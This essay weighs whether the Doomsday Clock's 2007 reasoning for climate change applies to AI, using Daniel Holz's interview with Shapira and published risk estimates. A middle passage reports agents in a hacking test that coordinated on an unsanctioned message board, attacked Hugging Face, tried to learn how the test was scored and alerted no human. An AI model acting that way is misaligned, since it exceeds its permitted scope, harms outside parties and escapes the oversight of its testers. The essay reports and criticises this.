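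The board did not give AI as the main reason for a setting in any of these years. In 2020, 2025 and 2026 it blamed political leaders for failing to deal with all the dangers at once. That explanation makes it impossible to say how much any one technology contributed. AI may account for some of the Clock's five-second move toward midnight since 2024, but leaders could have failed just as badly on nuclear weapons and the climate if language models had not existed.

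The Bulletin's standing description of the Clock also changed gradually. Until 2019 the Clock represented the danger from nuclear weapons, climate change and "new technologies emerging in other domains". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2020 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2020) changed the last item to "disruptive technologies in other domains", and by 2025 "man-made technologies" had replaced the whole list (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). AI fits all three descriptions, so the board could give it more space each year without announcing a decision. The directors had made a public case for climate change in 2007, and critics could test its details, including the 80 feet of water. For AI the board has published a series of specific worries, most of them about nuclear war, disease or disinformation. It has never compared AI with nuclear weapons, although the directors made that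 comparison for climate change, calling it "nearly as dire".

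## Whether the case for adding climate change carries over to AI

Nobody at the Bulletin seems to have cited the 2007 decision as a precedent for AI. John Mecklin, the Bulletin's editor, came closest in Salon's *Risk of nuclear catastrophe is worse than ever. We can change that* in June 2026. He recalled that the Bulletin formally took on climate change in 2007 and said that it now also covers a "grab bag of disruptive technologies", meaning any that could threaten civilization. He thus applied the same test to climate change and AI, but did not argue from one to the other. Holz prefers an older comparison, and told Shapira that the scientists who founded the Bulletin in 1945, alarmed by what they had built, offer an "extremely instructive" analogy with AI today.

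The 2007 decision is still a useful comparison because climate change is the only danger besides nuclear weapons whose place on the Clock the Bulletin has argued for at length. The directors relied on five points: people were causing the warming, its dangers were nearly as dire as those of nuclear weapons, scientists agreed about it, the harm had begun, and countries had to act together to stop it.

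### Human origin

AI is human-made, so it meets this condition. But it also casts doubt on the reason for the condition, which is the Bulletin's belief that people can control what they have created. That belief holds for carbon emissions, at least in principle, since people can shut down power stations. It would not hold for a misaligned AI system that had escaped control. People would still be responsible for that system, but having built it would not give them a way to fix it.

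### Severity

In February 2024 Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's chief executive, explained why the board had not put AI on the same level as nuclear weapons. She said AI leaders were calling their own technology existential and the Bulletin thought it should listen to them, but "we're not yet convinced that it's existential". Nor was the board convinced that AI was more than "just a tool that individuals still have control over".

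This holds AI to a stricter standard than the older dangers. Nuclear weapons are frightening in large part because a few individual leaders can each order a launch. If AI gave a small group the means to make an unstoppable pathogen, it would also threaten civilization while remaining entirely under human control.

Shapira objected instead that "not yet convinced" treats the risk as a yes-or-no question, whereas a danger with a 10% chance of ending civilization deserves attention long before anyone is convinced. Holz agreed this was fair and said his own number would probably have been different five years earlier. In Bronson's defence, he pointed out that the board has to publish a single clock time, without a range.

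Holz estimated the AI risk at 10 or 20% by 2050, with large uncertainties, but the scope of that estimate is not entirely clear. Shapira first asked about doom from uncontrollable AI, then gave his own figure of about 50% for rogue AI where "we've lost control", and Holz was responding to the second version. Later in the conversation, Holz was "more fuzzy" about what would happen after people lost control and would not say that everyone was then doomed. Yet he did not object when Shapira described the 10 to 20% as a chance of human extinction. The safest reading is that Holz thinks a loss of control is a serious possibility and could well be catastrophic.

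Even on that reading, AI compares well with climate change as a candidate for the Clock. Shapira estimated about a 1% chance that climate change directly kills half of humanity by 2050. Holz agreed that in the coming decades climate change would probably directly kill far fewer people than nuclear war, and that over that period it is by itself "not at the level of a full-on nuclear war." He defended including it among the dangers mainly as a threat multiplier, though he thought that burning all the remaining coal would make catastrophe very likely in the longer run.

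So the chair of the board no longer defends the central claim of 2007, at least for the three or four decades the directors had in mind. If "nearly as dire as nuclear weapons" is the standard, Holz's personal figures make a better case for AI than for climate change. But Holz is a physicist, and he told Shapira that he is much less expert in the arguments about AI than in those about other dangers.

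Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reports on a study in *The Lancet* that reached a similar conclusion about severity. The study grouped malicious use of AI with nuclear war as threats of extinction this century, both unlikely but apocalyptic if they came about. It supports counting AI because of misuse, whether or not misalignment is a problem.

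*Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's centre for international security (CISAC), likens AI to nuclear winter, the long cooling and crop failure that could follow a nuclear war. It rejects the comparison with a nuclear attack as misleadingly simple. If the nuclear winter comparison is right, AI's harm would build up gradually. The old objection to putting climate change on a clock, that no single moment counts as midnight, would then apply to AI too.

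### Scientific agreement

In 2007 the directors could rely on the IPCC, which had rated its finding about the cause of the warming "likely", meaning a chance of at least two in three. Governments approve the summaries of its reports line by line, so a government that disputes the findings contradicts what its own delegates accepted.

The nearest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out in February 2026. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, more than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organizations backed it. Like the IPCC, it reviews existing research and does not recommend policies. But governments do not approve its text line by line, and it has had only two editions, while the IPCC was about to publish its fourth assessment when the Clock moved in 2007. According to the report, expert opinion varies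 widely on the possibility of losing control of AI.

Published guesses about the danger from AI vary widely. In *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (2026), Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. According to Shapira, Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern AI, puts the chance of doom below 0.1%. In ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago AI experts say concerns about humanity's demise are overblown* (2026), computer scientists at Northwestern and at Holz's university called fears of an imminent threat largely exaggerated. The argument grew more heated in September 2026 after several executives endorsed slowing the technology down, according to the Associated Press' *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2026).

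This test does not clearly separate climate change from AI. In 2007 scientists agreed that people were warming the planet, but not that the warming would end civilization. Shapira made this point to Holz, saying that the IPCC's reports never give a high chance of extinction and describe losses closer to a tenth of the economy. Holz replied, correctly, that the reports do project severe effects on society, but severe effects fall short of the catastrophe that midnight represents. The directors' phrase "nearly as dire" was their own judgment, which no IPCC finding supported.

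The fair comparison is therefore between the reasoning in the two cases. Scientists firmly agreed on the cause of climate change and could use physics to estimate the range of temperatures it would produce. The step from those temperatures to the end of civilization was speculative. Almost nobody disputes that AI systems are becoming more capable, but researchers have nothing like a climate model for predicting how a more capable system will behave.

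Holz called the study of AI safety "very early", and students at the Existential Risk Laboratory he founded at the University of Chicago have tried and failed to reproduce some of the field's results. He thinks this is partly why reasonable people disagree so much. In the podcast interview *Daniel Holz on X-Risk and the Doomsday Clock* (Frazier, Holz and Patja, 2024), he stressed that the experts who expect trouble within a few years are "very mainstream scientists", and that most people in the field had failed to foresee how fast AI would improve. Such disagreement makes any estimate of the risk unreliable, including a low one.

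### Harm already under way

The board has mostly pointed to disinformation as evidence that AI is already causing harm. UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) lists generative AI's role in spreading false information among the reasons for the latest setting. Disinformation does real harm, but how much worse AI has made it is hard to measure, and the Bulletin was already worried about information warfare when few people had used a language model.

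Better evidence arrived in July 2026, six months after the board last set the Clock. While OpenAI was testing AI agents' hacking skills, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, published in August 2026 by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Tang describes a system that escaped its test to get the answers. METR's account differs slightly, in that the agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored. Tang adds that none of them tried to alert a human.

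No one had told the agents to attack an outside company, so the attack was a plain case of misalignment. It was also far from the global catastrophe that midnight represents, as was the loss of land in the Solomon Islands that Bronson cited for climate change. But oceanographers can estimate how much further the sea will rise for a given amount of warming, and no one can make a comparable estimate for a large group of AI agents.

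A second incident bears on the board's older worry, that AI could contribute to a nuclear war. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026), the Intercept's Sam Biddle complains that the technology world is too busy with imaginary doomsdays to notice a real one that had arisen between nuclear powers. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of the AI industry, drew a similar lesson in the *Guardian*. However, according to Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026), the reports they relied on had not been independently verified. If the reports are accurate, the incident is the kind the board has been warning about since 2020, but they are weak evidence until somebody confirms them.

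### The need for international action

The directors' 2007 call for global action applies to AI with little change, and many people have made the same call about AI. At a gathering in Rome in July 2026, more than a dozen Nobel laureates signed a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons. Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin (2026) reported for the Bulletin in *AI for peace* that the gathering urged leaders to halt the arms races in both. Later that month, Tang recounts, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support international cooperation on the pace at which AI improves itself. Tang argues that such cooperation is still needed despite the companies' own pledges.

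Carbon dioxide comes from every country, whereas a few companies in a few countries build the most advanced AI, so an agreement on AI would need far fewer signatures. But a single laboratory that ignores an AI agreement might cause the whole disaster, while a country that ignores a climate agreement adds only its own emissions. Holz told Shapira that a pause in AI development would probably be better for the world, but he was unsure it was achievable and wanted plans in case development continues.

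None of this shows that AI could end civilization. It shows what governments would have to do if it could.

### Misalignment and the published statement

Shapira mainly objected that the board had never explicitly acknowledged misalignment. Holz replied that members do discuss it. "We may not explicitly list it", he said, but it is one of the reasons they call AI a growing concern. He said he has the alignment problem in mind when he reads the statement's passages on regulation and guardrails. Shapira answered that nobody reading the statement would learn that the board's chair puts the risk at 10 to 20%. Holz said that would be unfortunate and promised to reread it.

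Shapira is right, because the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026) addresses the public and governments, who can't respond to ideas its writers left unstated. A government that followed the board's proposals on AI would talk to its rivals about pathogens and nuclear command, but would do nothing about systems that escape their makers' control.

At least one other board member takes misalignment very seriously. Jon Wolfsthal, a nuclear policy specialist, endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, as a "compelling case" that superhuman AI would almost certainly annihilate humanity. Holz said he basically agreed with the endorsement and that it was consistent with the board's statement, though the two are consistent only in that both call on governments to act.

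Holz also said of the dangers on the board's list, "We treat them all equally because they're all equally a concern." This is hard to accept as a description of the Clock, because in the same interview he called nuclear risk "much more present" than AI, and Mecklin told Salon that the board chose 85 seconds "in significant part" because it regards the nuclear risk as extreme. Holz probably meant that the board does not want readers to dismiss any of the dangers, which is a reasonable aim for a public warning. But his statement leaves readers unable to tell whether the board thinks AI is a danger comparable to nuclear war or a minor addition to it.

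By September Holz was speaking more strongly. In an American interview, he called AI an "extremely urgent threat" and compared it to the power of the atom. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) retold the interview in *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告：AI就是这个时代的原子弹* (2026). When the interviewer mentioned researchers who put the chance of extinction from AI at about 10%, Holz did not dispute the number, and he welcomed that people around the world could at last discuss such risks. The Chinese headline calls AI this era's atomic bomb, which goes further than his quoted words because he compared AI to the atom's power, not to a weapon.

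### How much of the danger belongs to AI

Holz described to Shapira a case in which an AI system in a nuclear command centre hallucinates an attack and a war follows, and asked whether nuclear weapons or AI had ended civilization. In 2024 the board had answered nearly the same question firmly, saying that the threat came from the weapons. Holz now treats the question as open and doubts that the distinction is always worth much time.

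Most real cases would be less clear, because AI need not control anything to cause a nuclear war. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published by the Bulletin in October 2026, the psychologist Paul Slovic and Herb Lin argue that today's systems could cause one with people nominally in charge throughout. They start from a weakness called psychic numbing, in which people's feelings fail to keep up with the number of victims.

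In one experiment, nearly 3,000 American adults read about a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city could end sooner, with no more American troops killed. When the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6% preferred it to fighting on. In a separate group, told that it would kill 2 million, 27.6% preferred it. The researchers then showed people both strikes together. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but support for using either one rose to 40%, because 100,000 deaths now looked moderate.

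The participants saw every figure stated plainly, so Slovic and Lin conclude that more accurate AI would not be enough to protect leaders from bad decisions. They add that AI can deliver warnings and images faster than anyone can take them in. In one of their imagined cases, a system correctly detects missile launchers moving, and a worried official reads too much into the movement.

The experiment supports the first half of this argument much better than the second. It shows that the options people are given can change how many of them accept a nuclear strike, which matters if software draws up the options. But the experiment did not involve AI, and its participants were survey respondents rather than presidents. The claim that AI would make things worse in a crisis is plausible but untested.

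Peter W. Singer, who writes about technology and war, takes the opposite view in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since both expect a human to start the war. They disagree about whether AI should share the blame.

Some invented figures show why this matters for a single clock. Suppose that over some period nuclear war has a 10% chance of ending civilization, climate change 1% and AI acting on its own 10%. If the dangers are independent, the chance of escaping all three is 0.90 × 0.99 × 0.90, or 80.2%, so the total risk is 19.8%. Suppose AI also makes nuclear war more likely, raising that risk from 10% to 15%.

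| Invented case | Nuclear war | Climate change | AI on its own | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent dangers | 10% | 1% | 10% | 19.8% |
| AI also raises nuclear risk | 15% | 1% | 10% | 24.3% |
| No AI | 10% | 1% | 0% | 10.9% |

Removing AI from the second case lowers the total from 24.3% to 10.9%, so AI accounts for 13.4 percentage points, not 10. A board that looked only at catastrophes caused directly by AI would miss part of that increase.

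Removing nuclear weapons from the second case also leaves 10.9%, so they account for 13.4 points too. Climate change accounts for 0.8. The three contributions add up to 27.5 points, more than the total risk, mostly because a war that AI helped to start is counted under both AI and nuclear weapons. The board can sensibly ask how much safer the world would be without AI, or without nuclear weapons, but it can't add those answers together, and there is no correct way to divide the total risk among the three.

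This also helps the case for climate change. If climate change rather than AI raised the nuclear risk from 10% to 15%, it would account for 5.3 points, even with only a 1% chance of ending civilization by itself. Holz uses this kind of comparison when he asks people to imagine the world with and without climate change. But nearly all of the 5.3 points comes from the five-point increase in nuclear risk, and nobody knows the real size of that increase for either climate change or AI.

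### One clock or several

Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risks who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has objected that the Clock's "grab bag of threats" can paralyse people. The objection has grown stronger as the board has added threats. People alarmed about nuclear war can press for a particular treaty, but they have no obvious place to begin when told that nuclear weapons, climate change, pathogens and AI have together moved the Clock four seconds closer to midnight.

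The invented figures give some support to Bronson's defence of a single measure of the overall danger to humanity, because separate gauges for nuclear weapons and AI would either count the same war twice or leave it out. Mecklin defends the Clock by pointing to the size of its audience, which he puts somewhere between the high tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions. Both defences allow the board to say which dangers worry it most.

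AI already has a separate gauge, the AI Safety Clock, which IMD, a business school in Lausanne, started in September 2024 at 29 minutes to midnight. By September 2025, IMD had moved it to 20 minutes. Midnight represents the arrival of uncontrolled artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks and acts without human oversight. The clock's researchers follow technical advances and regulation, and consider how capable AI systems are, how independently they act and how far they can affect the physical world.

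Readers of IMD's clock at least know which danger it refers to. But its minutes are as much a matter of judgment as the Bulletin's seconds. The two clocks can't be compared, so IMD's 20 minutes and the Bulletin's 85 seconds don't show that AI is a small part of the total danger. IMD's clock is also a poor guide to the dangers in Slovic and Lin's article, which don't require general intelligence and leave people formally in control.

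Shapira suggested that the Bulletin keep its clock and publish a table translating the time into probabilities. Holz loved the idea, and his unfinished equation would be a step toward it. A smaller change would be for the board to rank the dangers in words, as it did in 2020.

The Bulletin is expected to announce its next setting in January 2027, according to Talker News' *Will the Doomsday Clock tick closer to midnight in 2027?* (2026). It will be the first setting since the break-in at Hugging Face. Five months before the break-in, Holz told Shapira that the board would probably become more specific about the different dangers of AI "as the years go on".
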